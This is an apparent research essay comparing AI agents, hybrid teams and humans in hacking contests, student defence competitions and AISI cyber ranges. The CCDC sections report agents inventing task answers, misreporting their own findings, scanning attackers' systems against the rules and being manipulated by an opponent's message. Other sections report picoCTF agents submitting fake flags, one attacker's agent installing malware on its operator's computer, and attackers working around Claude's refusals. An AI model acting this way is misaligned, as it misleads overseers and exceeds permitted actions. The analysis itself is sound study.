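Extra engineering made little difference in this contest. CAI's developers had spent about 500 hours on their system, while Palisade gave an off-the-shelf copy of Claude Code some instructions for CTFs and finished one place lower. The engineering mattered much more a week later at Cyber Apocalypse, a Hack The Box competition with 8,129 teams and 62 challenges. CAI solved 20 and came 859th, in the top 11% of all teams and the top 22% of those that solved at least one challenge. Palisade's Claude Code solved only 5, because about two-thirds of the challenges required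 interacting with other machines and Palisade had not set it up to do that.

Petrov and Volkov estimated from the Cyber Apocalypse results that AI had a 50% chance of solving a challenge that took the median participant about an hour. The Decoder's *AI agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions* gives their figure for the top 1% of human teams as 1.3 hours. These estimates could be wrong in either direction. Participants' times ran from first opening a challenge to submitting the flag, so they included any breaks. But CAI's operators stopped it after three hours, and it might have solved longer challenges with more time.

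### Fast starts and slow finishes

In 2025, Anthropic entered Claude in several hacking competitions designed for people. In picoCTF, which Carnegie Mellon University runs mainly for students, Claude solved 32 of 41 challenges and placed 297th out of 10,460 teams. It progressed most slowly when a researcher typed challenges into a chat window by hand, and did far better with direct access to a computer with security tools. Students at William & Mary similarly lost time relaying commands for their chat assistant.

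In the AI vs Humans competition, Claude worked alone. The researcher responsible was moving house, started Claude 32 minutes late and then went back to the move. Claude solved 19 challenges and finished 30th. Petrov and Volkov list an entrant from an unnamed AI laboratory with the same score and rank, presumably Claude.

In April, Claude solved no challenges at two harder contests, PlaidCTF and the qualifier for DEF CON, which is one of the most difficult competitions. About 70% of all teams at PlaidCTF also scored zero. In June, Claude entered an invitation-only contest run by Airbnb for about 180 teams of up to five people from technology companies. It solved 13 of the 30 challenges in the first hour and was in fourth place. Over the next two days it solved only two more and fell to 39th.

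CAI also tended to start fast and then lose ground. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano et al., 2025) describes CAI's entries in five contests, four of which included human teams.

| Contest in 2025 | Entrant | Teams | Early rank | Final rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI vs Humans | CAI | 403 | 6th after 3 hours | 20th |
| Cyber Apocalypse | CAI | 8,129 | 22nd after 3 hours | 859th |
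| Airbnb | Claude | about 180 | 4th after 1 hour | 39th |
| Dragos | CAI | over 1,200 | 1st after 7–8 hours | 6th |
| Pointer Overflow | CAI | 635 | 14th after 24 hours | 21st |

CAI's operators stopped it early in several of these contests, so the extra time that other teams had explains some of its fall in the rankings, but not all of it. At Dragos, a 48-hour contest about industrial control systems, the operators paused CAI after 24 hours, but it had scored its last points at 20.3 hours. By then it had failed to solve a challenge worth 1,000 points, and three human teams finished exactly 1,000 points ahead of it.

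Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues emphasise that CAI was 37% faster than the best human teams at Dragos. The 37% figure compares CAI's scoring rate up to 10,000 points with the average rate of five human teams, one of which took more than 20 hours to reach that score. CAI reached it in 5.42 hours, and the fastest human team did so about ten minutes later.

CAI joined the 64-day Pointer Overflow contest on day 51 and solved 44 challenges in 8.5 hours, leaving 27% of the challenges unsolved. Its developers calculate that it would have reached the maximum score with about 48 hours of operation. That assumes it would have kept solving challenges at its average rate, which Claude's result at Airbnb suggests is unlikely.

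A team could have such an agent solve the easier challenges in the first few hours while people concentrate on the rest. After the first hour of Airbnb's contest, Claude still had 17 of the 30 challenges unsolved, which a human teammate could have tried. We can't tell from these contests how much a teammate would have added, because nobody entered the same agent both with and without one.

### NeuroGrid and the meaning of "AI-augmented"

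In November 2025, Hack The Box gave the same 36 challenges to AI teams and human-only teams in a 72-hour competition called NeuroGrid, and 120 AI teams and 958 human teams each attempted at least one. Hack The Box's March 2026 report, *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*, gives the following advantages for the AI teams.

| Teams compared | AI teams' solve rate relative to human-only teams |
|---|---|
| All active teams | 3.2 times |
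| Top 25% of each group | 2.84 times |
| Top 10% | 2.3 times |
| Top 5% | 1.69 times |

The best human team completed all 36 challenges, while the best AI team completed 32. Three challenges defeated every AI team.

Hack The Box calculated these ratios by dividing the AI teams' solve rate by the human teams' rate for each challenge and then averaging the results, so a hard challenge that few human teams solved can have a large effect on the average. Suppose AI teams solve an easy challenge 60% of the time and a hard one 10% of the time, while human teams solve them 50% and 2% of the time. The average ratio is 3.1, although the AI teams' average solve rate is only about a third higher, at 35% against 26%.

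Only 46% of active human teams solved at least one challenge, compared with about 73% of AI teams. Among teams that solved something, the AI teams had a solve rate of 27% and the human teams 16%, a ratio of 1.7. The AI teams' overall advantage may therefore come partly from casual participants, who would be more likely to enter an ordinary contest than to set up an agent for a special one.

The comparison between the two best teams has the opposite problem, because the human side had eight times as many entrants and so more chances to include an exceptional team, even if the two groups were otherwise equally strong. Five per cent of the active teams in each group came to 48 human teams and six AI teams.

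Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report that CAI won the AI competition with 41 of 45 flags, while Hack The Box gives its score as 32 of 36 challenges. The two figures probably describe the same result, since some NeuroGrid challenges contained several flags. If CAI's four missing flags belonged to four different challenges, it completed exactly 32.

How much people helped the AI entrants is less clear. Hack The Box calls the same entrants both "AI-agent teams" and "AI-augmented teams" and describes them as having "human-in-the-loop oversight". Its report does not specify any limits on what the humans could do.

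In *Neurogrid CTF*, the fifth-placed entrant, 0ca (2025), described the event as AI-only and reported solving no challenges manually. But 0ca monitored the agents, prompted them to try new approaches when they gave up, and switched to other models when progress slowed. Five of the solves came from a more interactive phase that 0ca labelled "human-in-the-loop". CAI's developers likewise call their agent autonomous but mention people "teleoperating" it.

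NeuroGrid measured neither full autonomy nor what people and AI could achieve when working together as closely as possible. Its data can support the claim that teams using AI usually did better than different teams without it, but not Hack The Box's conclusion that hybrid teams win at every skill level, because no group of agents had to work without people.

0ca reports that the top human team solved all three of the challenges that no AI team solved. Two involved exploiting flaws in compiled programs, a kind of challenge that no team solved at CSAW either. Any help the AI teams' supervisors gave on these challenges was not enough, perhaps because the supervisors lacked the necessary skill or held back because they thought the contest was for autonomous agents. 0ca also suspects that poor tools contributed, because the output of debugging software quickly filled the models' limited working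 memory.

Hack The Box, which sells cybersecurity training, interprets the results as a reason to invest in skilled people. Among elite teams, the AI teams still solved about twice as much in coding (2.09 times) and reverse engineering (2.17 times), although Hack The Box argues that AI's advantage nearly disappears in these "creative" subjects. It also describes hard challenges as a ceiling for AI because the AI teams' advantage fell from 3.89 times on medium challenges to 2.97 times on hard ones. The three unsolved challenges are better evidence of a ceiling than these ratios, since the advantage on hard challenges was still higher than the 2.40 times on the easiest ones.

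Accounts of the teams' speed also differ. Hack The Box reports that AI teams were about four times as fast as human-only teams among the top 5% and 1.4 times as fast overall. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* has the same result for the elite teams but describes AI teams as slightly slower on average. IT Brief New Zealand reports that lower-performing AI teams were 12.5% slower than comparable human teams, often because they got stuck in unproductive loops. Hack The Box linked those delays to limited oversight and limited skill with the tools. If so, closer human oversight could have saved time.

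### Contests where many teams solve everything

Autonomous agents did much better in easy and medium contests in early 2026. Qiushi, the developer of one agent, reports in *24 Hours, 40 Challenges* that the agent solved 40 of 44 challenges at BearcatCTF in 24 hours without supervision and came 20th of 362 teams.

BSidesSF, a contest in San Francisco, changed even more. In 2025, only the winning team came close to solving every challenge. In 2026, 16 teams solved them all, and at least 25 teams solved each challenge. Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026), an account by a participant from a security firm, reports that the top ten teams had fully automated the process, and that Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex could solve every challenge except a few that required research in public sources.

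The participant's own method was closer to a hybrid team. They started Claude Code on each challenge, watched its progress, occasionally steered it and tried some interesting challenges by hand. They solved nearly every challenge this way but did not reach the top ten. Speed decided the ranking among teams with equal scores. The leading systems started on each new challenge as soon as it appeared and submitted flags without waiting for anyone, so steering them would mostly have slowed them down.

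The winning team had also automated some of the help that people gave at William & Mary. It ran several models in parallel, and when one got stuck, a coordinating model sent it useful discoveries from the others. Include Security gives no figures for how often this helped, so it is unclear whether the coordinator could match an expert's hints. Running several models also costs more, so a high rank in such a contest may reflect a larger budget as well as better engineering.

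Claude came 297th at picoCTF in 2025. In 2026, the competition had 2,978 teams, and the top 50 all solved every challenge. Kearns, Jones and colleagues (2026) compared six years of picoCTF results in *Skill or Shortcut*.

| picoCTF | 2021–2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hard challenges solved by teams ranked 6th to 50th | 71% to 92% | 100% |
| Points between 1st and 50th place | 1,000 to 5,150 | 0 |
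| Median time until someone first solved a hard challenge | 40 to 340 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Hard-challenge solve rate across the whole field | 5% to 7% | over 18% |

Beginners also did better. Nearly half of active first-time participants solved at least one hard challenge in 2026, compared with 20% to 26% in most earlier years. Half of American middle and high school teams solved one, up from about one in five the year before.

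Kearns and colleagues could not observe whether teams used AI. They infer that teams did because the results changed suddenly, and they argue against other explanations. They consider the challenges as difficult as in earlier years. A leak of the answers would normally produce a late burst of solves among weaker teams, but in 2026 the fast solves began as soon as the contest opened. They also argue that a more talented group of entrants should have improved results across the field, but people returning from earlier years improved their ranking less often than before.

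That last argument is weak. A returning participant can get better and still fall in the rankings if newcomers improve faster, and the researchers suspect that the later group of returning participants was broader and less specialised. The five-minute solves are much more convincing evidence of AI use, but they don't show how many teams used autonomous agents and how many used AI under close human direction.

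Some picoCTF participants let agents submit flags without checking them. The agents found fake flags on websites that claimed to have the answers and submitted them as their own. The organisers disqualified some participants for automated behaviour that broke the rules, and several of those participants contacted the organisers to argue that they had not meant to cheat. A person who checked where the flags came from could have prevented this. Kearns and colleagues consider this finding preliminary because it comes from a small group of participants and relies partly on self-reports.

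### Agents in the strongest teams

Hack The Box's 2026 Global Cyber Skills Benchmark let teams register accounts for AI agents alongside their human members. *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 17 of the top 25 teams and 33 of the top 100 had an agent. Agents made up 2.7% of registered accounts and submitted 4.2% of the flags.

These figures do not show that agents caused the teams' high rankings. Strong teams may adopt new tools sooner, in which case agents would be common among top teams even if they contributed nothing. Hack The Box says explicitly that its findings do not establish that AI caused better performance (Woollacott, 2026, *Top security teams use AI agents, says Hack The Box*). The small share of flags from agent accounts doesn't show that agents were unimportant either, since a person could submit a flag that an agent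 had found.

Fifteen teams completed every challenge in 2026, up from three in 2025 and two in 2024. The median solve came 13.8 hours into the competition, compared with 26 hours in 2024. Better AI may have contributed to both changes, but the number and mix of challenges, the participants and their preparation also differed between years.

The Codegate final in Seoul, on 23 and 24 July 2026, offers a better comparison between autonomous agents and strong hybrid teams. 유 (2026), in *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직*, reports that the first "AI hacker" to reach the final came 18th in the general division. Observers thought it still could not match human strategy and judgement on complex problems. But the same report attributes victory to a strategy of combining several AI models, so the winners who beat the AI entrant were also using AI.

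This result is consistent with the idea that a skilled person still improves on AI in difficult contests. But with only one autonomous entrant, the result doesn't show whether the winners' advantage came from human judgement or from that agent's weaknesses. The winners may simply have used better models or spent more on them.

### Separate scoreboards and bans

Some organisers have tried to separate human skill from AI assistance. KalmarCTF let teams that declared they used little AI appear on a "humans only" scoreboard. According to *ritsec 2026*, KalmarCTF offered no prizes for that ranking, which removed much of the incentive to lie. RITSEC 2026 instead banned the use of language models to solve challenges and strictly enforced the ban.

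LakeCTF, a competition at the Swiss university EPFL, also banned AI. One of its founders told EPFL that it was the first major open CTF to do so completely and that players had reacted surprisingly well. LakeCTF's *The no-LLM policy* complains that the most competitive way to play was now to improve one's agents rather than learn a subject.

*CTFs and AI*, a comparison of such measures, points out that teams can cheat if organisers provide separate scoreboards for entries with and without AI. At NorthSec 2026, teams had to report their use of AI when they submitted a flag, but organisers could not be sure the answers were true. Challenges where AI helped only a little are also difficult to classify.

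Even honest scoreboards of this kind would not show whether hybrid teams outperform agents, because the "AI" scoreboard would include both autonomous systems and people who gave their agents constant help. HalCTF, held at DEF CON 2026, avoided this mixture by admitting only autonomous agents. Its rules, published in AI Village's *HalCTF Player Preview*, prohibited any human involvement after a team submitted its agent.

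### Whether these contests are a solved game

In December 2025 Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues called Jeopardy-style CTFs "a solved game for well-engineered AI agents", but their results did not yet justify that. Their agent, CAI, finished first only at NeuroGrid, where it competed against other AI teams. They claim it was twenty times faster there than human teams, which they say needed more than 24 hours to reach a score CAI reached in 64 minutes. But elsewhere in the paper they identify the competitor that took more than 24 hours as 0ca, another AI entrant. CAI's developers work for the company that sells it, so they had a commercial reason to present its results favourably.

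They also acknowledge a "last 5%" of challenges that resisted automation. These required unusual cultural knowledge, were designed to frustrate automated analysis, or had several stages with hidden connections. A few such challenges can decide a contest, because many competitions award more points for challenges that few teams solve. At BSidesSF, the hardest are worth up to ten times as much as the easiest.

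The claim was much closer to the truth by spring 2026, at least for easy and medium contests. Many teams completed every challenge at BSidesSF and picoCTF, usually with AI at BSidesSF and probably with it at picoCTF. The fact that an agent stopped improving after the first hour in June 2025 is therefore weak evidence of what its successors could do nine months later.

In April 2026 Include Security reported that AI still could not solve most challenges at DEF CON or hxp, two elite competitions, without human help. Its examples were from the previous year, however. At DEF CON in August 2025, teams solved two challenges with major help from AI, and by December agents could apparently solve hxp's cryptography challenges alone. Experienced players told the firm that AI had more trouble with poorly documented software and with subjects that had few published solutions.

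*The CTF scene is dead*, a 1 May 2026 essay by a player who had competed in leading international teams, accepts that AI could not solve everything at DEF CON. But its author thinks this does little to save open competitions, because most players never reach elite finals. If agents can win the easier qualifying rounds, fewer skilled people will reach the challenges that still require human skill. The essay also argues that rankings increasingly depend on who can afford to run the most agents. *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund*, by the security firm OtterSec, makes the same complaint, and the firm has committed $100,000 to support competitions that try to remain competitive despite AI.

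Codegate's result in July 2026 is the latest sign that people contributed at the highest level, and models have improved since then. On the evidence up to that point, people added little to the score in easy and medium contests but probably still helped the strongest teams on the hardest challenges. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues want organisers to replace Jeopardy-style contests with attack-defence ones. They expect people to keep an advantage in that format for now because opponents can respond to what an agent does.

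## Contests with an opponent who fights back

A Jeopardy-style challenge stays the same however many times an agent attempts it, but a live opponent may notice the first failed attempt and fix the weakness before the second. Defenders must repair systems while keeping them running, so a clumsy repair loses points immediately.

Whether people keep the advantage that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues expect in such contests depends partly on how much time their checking costs.

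Suppose a person checks each of an agent's repairs before it goes live, and the service stays down in the meantime. A share *p* of the repairs are bad, the person catches a share *c* of the bad ones, and a bad repair that gets through keeps the service down for another *L* minutes. If the person never rejects a good repair and can correct a bad one instantly, checking saves time only when it takes less than

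*p* × *c* × *L*

minutes per repair. If one repair in ten is bad, the person catches half of the bad ones and each costs an hour, the check must take under three minutes. If a bad repair costs five hours, the person can spend up to 15 minutes on each check.

### A contest between machines

In August 2016 the US military research agency DARPA held the Cyber Grand Challenge, an attack-defence contest between machines, in Las Vegas. *From mayhem to multi-agent hackers* (Shapira, 2026) describes seven systems that, with no human guidance during the contest, had to find flaws in unfamiliar programs, attack one another, and repair their own software without breaking it.

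The winner, Mayhem, then played against human teams in the 2016 DEF CON final, which was also an attack-defence contest, and came last of 15. Mayhem had no language model and relied on older methods of automatic program analysis, so its result is weak evidence about present-day agents. The human teams were allowed to use automated tools too, so this was closer to a win for hybrid teams than for people working unaided.

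### Agents in student defence contests

The best evidence on modern agents comes from the Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition (CCDC), a series of contests for American university teams. UT San Antonio's *Students from the College of AI, Cyber and Computing identify strengths* (2026) explains that the students administer a simulated company network and work to keep its systems running. Experienced volunteers attack the network, and the students only defend it. Teams earn points for keeping services up and for completing business tasks the organisers assign during the contest, and they lose points when attackers break in or steal data.

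Four entries by teams of Claude agents have published placings.

| Contest | Agents' place | Differences from the student teams |
|---|---|---|
| Western qualifier, February 2025 | 10th of 28 | Attacked less aggressively |
| Western regional, March 2025 | 6th of 9 | No physical devices to defend |
| Western regional, March 2026 | 5th of 9 | No physical devices to defend |
| National final, April 2026 | 7th of 11 | Each team faced its own attackers |

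Anthropic describes the first entry, which lasted eight hours, as a preliminary experiment. Its staff had accidentally given Claude an outdated version of a tool for running commands. With better tools at the two-day regional, Claude's services withstood attacks that hit the human teams' services harder. Unlike the students, Claude did not have to defend security cameras.

Some of Claude's failures would have been easy for a person to fix. One server played an animation of an aquarium to anyone who logged in. The fish drawings filled Claude's working memory, the system summarised that memory for a fresh copy of Claude, and the new copy lost the goal of logging in, so Claude never got into that server. The Anthropic researcher Keane Lucas points out in Axios' *Anthropic pits Claude AI model against human hackers* (2025) that a person could stop the animation with a single key combination.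 At a qualifying contest, Claude eventually drifted into what Anthropic calls quasi-philosophical rumination and stopped working.

A supervisor could notice either failure at a glance. In Microsoft's phishing experiment, by contrast, analysts often missed the agent's mistakes, which came with plausible reasons. How much a supervisor adds to a defending team therefore depends partly on whether its agents' mistakes are obvious.

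### More answers and fewer working services

*Swarnam at WRCCDC Regionals* (Qweary, 2026) is an attacker's account of the March 2026 regional. Two Anthropic research fellows entered a team of 30 to 40 Claude agents. The agents received the same network and business tasks as eight student teams, except those involving physical hardware.

The agents kept fewer services running and lost more points to attackers than most of the student teams. Qweary believes the agents submitted more responses to the business tasks than all the student teams combined. The judges rejected over half of the agents' responses as nonsensical, invented or incomplete. If the judges rejected 60%, the agents would still have had more than three times as many acceptable responses as the average student team submitted in total, which may explain how the agents reached fifth place.

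A human teammate is well suited to those responses. Checking a report for a few minutes before sending it doesn't take any service down, so the delay does much less harm than it would during a repair.

The agents' reports of their own successes were also unreliable. On the second day, they printed a message to the attackers listing the intrusions they had detected. According to Qweary, the address they identified as the attackers' control server was wrong, and a suspicious account they had correctly found was a decoy.

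The attackers replied by suggesting that the agents look more closely at some of their own services. Just afterwards, another attacker took down the team's router. When it came back, the agents began restoring services and then shut some of them down again, apparently because they now believed that the attackers had compromised them. They eventually corrected this, but lost a lot of time. The agents also scanned the attackers' systems, which the rules forbid, and the organisers had to step in.

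Qweary infers that the message caused the shutdowns, though the router failure may also have contributed. If the inference is right, this is the clearest case in these contests of an opponent turning an agent's behaviour against it. A human captain might have ignored the message. But at the national final a month later, attackers posing as organisers persuaded one student team to hand over a username and password.

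Anthropic had given each student team at the regional $100 of credit for Claude, and the teams evidently used it, because one attacker obtained every student team's conversations with the model. So the contest compared one autonomous team with eight teams of people who had AI help, and the autonomous team finished in the middle. It also showed a risk of hybrid work that would not appear in a Jeopardy-style contest, which is that an opponent who reads a team's conversations with its assistant learns what the team knows and plans.

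In a year of rapid progress in AI, Anthropic's agents rose only from sixth to fifth out of nine teams. This small gain is weaker evidence of stagnation than it seems, because rank is relative and the other teams were improving too. By 2026 the students had Claude, and so did many of the attackers.

### Seventh of eleven at the national final

Ten student teams of eight people each competed in the national final in April 2026. Anthropic entered a team of up to 32 AI agents, which worked with little help from its staff. Dakota State University won and the agents came seventh, according to The Star's *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report.

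The agents finished ahead of four student teams that had qualified at regional contests. That is a strong result for a team that came fifth in its own regional, where only the top two could advance.

But the eleven teams did not face equal opposition. Qweary (2026), in *Swarnam at NCCDC Nationals*, explains that the organisers assigned two to four of roughly 30 attackers to each team, and that attackers very rarely targeted other teams. The student team Qweary faced was the first to discover malicious software that the attackers had planted on every team's network, and its network was the only one that stayed up when the software activated. It still finished sixth, one place above the agents, perhaps because its four attackers were unusually good. The agents might have placed higher or lower against the same four people.

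The agents' opponents were David Cowen and Evan Anderson, two security professionals who used Claude Code to plan and carry out their attacks. They kept their own agents "on a tight leash", assigning them particular tasks and trying to catch serious mistakes, but sometimes left them running while they went out for food. During one lunch, an agent detected that the defenders had installed new software, broke into the machine it was on and shared the access with the other agents.

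Dan Borges, who was attacking a student team, gave his agents repetitive work across dozens of machines while he planned the next stage. One agent started installing malicious software on Borges's own computer to learn what the software could do. Borges saw the mistake immediately, but an operator who was away at lunch would not have seen it in time to intervene right away. The same loose supervision that let Cowen's agent succeed could therefore have caused harm with a different agent.

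Cowen and Anderson's attack on the Claude team pitted a hybrid team against an autonomous one, but it can't show which arrangement is stronger because the two sides had different jobs. Defenders in CCDC inherit a network with weaknesses and have to protect all of it, while an attacker can score by finding one way in. In a fair test, both kinds of team would defend the same network against the same attackers.

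### What agents added for the attackers

Qweary built a system of Claude agents three weeks before the 2026 regional and reported more than 30 successful attacks to the scorers on the first day of the contest. At earlier events, five to ten had been a good total. The agents may not account for all of the increase, because the network had nearly twice as many scored services as the networks at that year's earlier practice contests, and Qweary had gained experience over the season.

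The organisers also had eight student volunteers on the attacking side, four with Qweary's system and four without it. Qweary calls the difference in output "immense" but gives no scores for the two groups, and nobody assigned the students to them at random. Even a measured difference would show only that people did better with the system than without it, because both groups consisted of people. Qweary says the system also surprised experienced attackers when it worked independently, but gives no separate results for that work.

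Students who were new to agents often did not know how to redirect the system when it did something unexpected, and some went back to less effective methods. Novices at William & Mary had similar trouble with a chat assistant. Qweary concluded that a short guide could not make up for the students' inexperience during a contest and that they would have needed a day or two of preparation.

At the national final, Claude repeatedly refused to attack a simulated water-treatment plant. Several attackers ran into refusals of this kind and had to spend time getting the model to work at all, which had little to do with hacking skill. An autonomous attacker using the same model would have met the same refusals with nobody to respond to them, so some of the benefit of having a human operator came from dealing with the model's safety restrictions rather than making up for a gap in its ability.

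### Finding and repairing flaws without an opponent

Autonomous systems did much better in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, whose final results came out in August 2025. Before the final, DARPA (2025) said that all seven finalists had built software that "automatically identifies and patches vulnerabilities in source code". Georgia Tech, whose students and staff belonged to the winning Team Atlanta, reports that the systems worked with minimal human assistance and had 143 hours to analyse 53 software projects.

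In the final, the seven systems together found 54 of the 63 flaws the organisers had planted and repaired 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. In the semifinal a year earlier, the systems had found only 37% of the planted flaws and repaired 25%. DARPA's 68% repair rate for the final is the share of all planted flaws; the systems repaired about 80% of the planted flaws they found. These totals combine seven systems, so any single system may have found considerably fewer.

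The systems submitted repairs in 45 minutes on average. The average cost was about $152 per competition task, not per flaw found and repaired. DARPA compares this with the hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars that companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws, but those rewards don't measure what it would have cost to have a person do the same tasks.

Although this contest was about defence, nobody broke into the software while the systems were repairing it, and the systems did not have to keep a company running at the same time. The contest was therefore more like a Jeopardy-style contest than like CCDC. No human or hybrid team took part, so the results can't show whether a person would have found any of the nine flaws that all seven systems missed, or how much longer that would have taken.

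### Codegate and DEF CON in 2026

The July 2026 Codegate final was Jeopardy-style, although the contest's Korean name describes it as a hacking defence contest. The "AI hacker" was a guest entrant that the Korean university KAIST had developed with the contest's organisers, and it worked without human intervention. 김 (2026), in *KAIST AI해커 7위...수시로 순위 변경*, followed its progress at the venue. An hour after the start, it had 750 points and was 18th of 21 teams. Four hours in, it was seventh and had briefly been higher. It fell back over the remaining 20 hours and finished 18th.

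The scoring may account for part of that fall. Each challenge lost value as more teams solved it, so points from easy challenges shrank as slower teams caught up. An official also said that many teams initially held back answers while they checked them, which would have raised the early ranking of an agent that submitted at once. The published reports give the agent's final place but not its final score, so it is unclear how far it finished behind the winners.

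*'코드게이트 2026' 성료...일본팀 일반부 우승* (김, 2026) reports that the same entrant came second in the junior division. The juniors were under 19 and competed individually for 12 hours, whereas teams in the general division competed for 24 hours. The agent could therefore beat almost all of the best young individuals but few of the best teams. The longer contest, the stronger opponents and the AI models that 유 credits for the winners' success could each explain the difference.

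DEF CON's final in August 2026 was an attack-defence contest. Georgia Tech reports that a team called Blue Water won with 578,103 points, ahead of 454,797 for the runner-up and 425,686 for third place. The report mentions no autonomous entrant and does not describe the rules on AI or how much the teams used it. Blue Water combined members of six teams, including BunkyoWesterns, the Japanese team that had won Codegate a month earlier. If 유's account of the Codegate win is right, some Blue Water members were used to working with several AI models.

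Include Security reported that AI was of little use on all but two of DEF CON's 2025 challenges. Nobody has published a comparable breakdown for 2026, but Kevin Stevens, a member of Blue Water, described one specific contribution. A new rule let teams regain some of the points they had lost when an opponent stole a flag if they could recover that flag from recorded network traffic, and Stevens built and maintained a service to do this. People can therefore help by building automation for an unfamiliar rule, without stepping in while an agent works, although a good coding agent might have built the service too.

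### Whether the format still favours people

In early 2026, agents did much worse in live defence than in puzzles. Teams with fully automated systems filled the top places in the BSidesSF puzzle contest that spring, while Claude's agents finished in the middle of the field in two live-defence contests against students. This is the best evidence that contests with a live opponent still favoured people, or at least people with AI help.

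Whether the opponent caused the gap is less certain. The aquarium, the rumination and the invented answers to business tasks would have caused trouble even on a network that nobody was attacking. Only the self-inflicted shutdowns clearly involved an opponent's reaction. Anthropic attributed much of the difficulty of automating network defence to long tasks and limited memory. CCDC also gives a team many different jobs over two days, which could be hard for agents even without attackers.

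If long tasks were the main obstacle, it has probably shrunk since April. Kovacs reported in December 2026 that GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the most difficult cyber range AISI had built (*UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*). Resistance to deception may not have improved at the same rate, because an agent can learn to work for longer without learning to doubt a message from its opponent. No published collegiate contest has tested the newer models.

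CCDC organisers could test fairly easily how much a person adds to a team of AI agents. Anthropic entered two teams of agents in the 2026 western qualifier. If two identical teams faced the same attackers and only one had a human captain, the difference in their scores would be a first measurement of what the captain added. The result from a single pair of teams would still depend a lot on luck, but the organisers could repeat the comparison at each regional contest.

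## AI agents attacking simulated networks without human help

In the student defence contests, a team of agents competed once against attackers who might have been unusually good or bad. A cyber range allows a more controlled test, because researchers can have an agent attack the same simulated network many times and count its successes.

Ranges test whether an agent can plan, keep track of what it has learned over many hours and recover when an approach fails, which CTF puzzles largely don't test. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) points out that even expert-level CTF challenges test particular skills in isolation, whereas a real attacker has to link dozens of steps across several machines and parts of a network.

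Long chains of steps magnify small differences in reliability. For example, a hypothetical agent that completes each of 32 steps 96.3% of the time, and cannot retry, would finish the whole chain 30% of the time. Raising the per-step rate to 98.4% would double that to 60%. Real agents can retry, so the arithmetic is only a rough guide, but it suggests that a person could greatly improve an agent's results on a simulated network while doing very little. If a single step stops the agent in half of its runs and nothing else ever does, someone who helps only at that step doubles the success rate.

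### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI's first corporate range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from exploring the network to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos solved 73% of AISI's expert-level puzzles, so being skilled at individual tasks did not mean it could reliably complete a whole attack.

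If the three successful runs completed all 32 steps, the seven failures must have averaged about 18. A person helping Mythos would usually have joined an attack that was more than halfway through. If the runs were independent, restarting the agent after each failure would have succeeded about 30% of the time, so a person would have had to succeed more often than that to be more useful than a restart.

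The second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on industrial control equipment. Mythos did not complete it in April because it got stuck in the part of the network made up of ordinary office computers, so the failure is poor evidence about its ability to attack industrial systems. A general network specialist might have been the most useful teammate there, since the agent never got far enough to need an expert in industrial equipment.

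In May, AISI reported results for a newer version of Mythos Preview. It solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved The Last Ones in 3 of 10. If the two versions of Mythos were equally good at The Last Ones, the newer one would score at least three more successes than the older one by chance about one time in eight. Its success on Cooling Tower is further evidence that the newer version is better.

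Both ranges were easier to attack than a typical company's network. The agent started with access to the network, and the networks lacked many common defences. Nobody was trying to stop the attack, and the agent was not penalised for setting off alerts. A person who could keep the attack quiet would therefore not have improved the team's result, although that skill could decide whether a real attack succeeded.

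### Zero Energy

On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from a much harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. The range took five months to design, build and secure. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed its design, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

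AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the range had stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. Someone attempting a CTF puzzle can keep going after many failures because they know a solution exists. The designers of Zero Energy had tried to leave no way through, so an agent had to work out whether a line of attack was worth more time.

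AISI tested three OpenAI models, without any human help.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time to solve | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) warns against comparing those five hours with the five months people spent on the range, because they spent that time building the network, not attacking it. AISI thinks GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

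A larger token budget doesn't explain why GPT-6.2 Astra did so well. Its median run used 73.1 million tokens, fewer than the 100 million AISI allowed Mythos on the easier ranges in April.

The agents also did work that people had often done for them in earlier tests. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the agents received only the objective, which was to gain administrative control of the network's research section. They formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. In Yu and colleagues' penetration test, people often told the agent what to do next. The Astra models evidently did not need such direction on Zero Energy, though they might have finished sooner with it.

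Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said nobody had expected a model to solve the range until 2027, according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

### How hard the network really was

A mistake in setting up Zero Energy gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no login details, but they effectively started as attackers who already had a foothold in the network. The 23 successes therefore show that the models could take over the network from inside, but not whether they could have broken in from the internet. Attackers also started with access in AISI's earlier ranges. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

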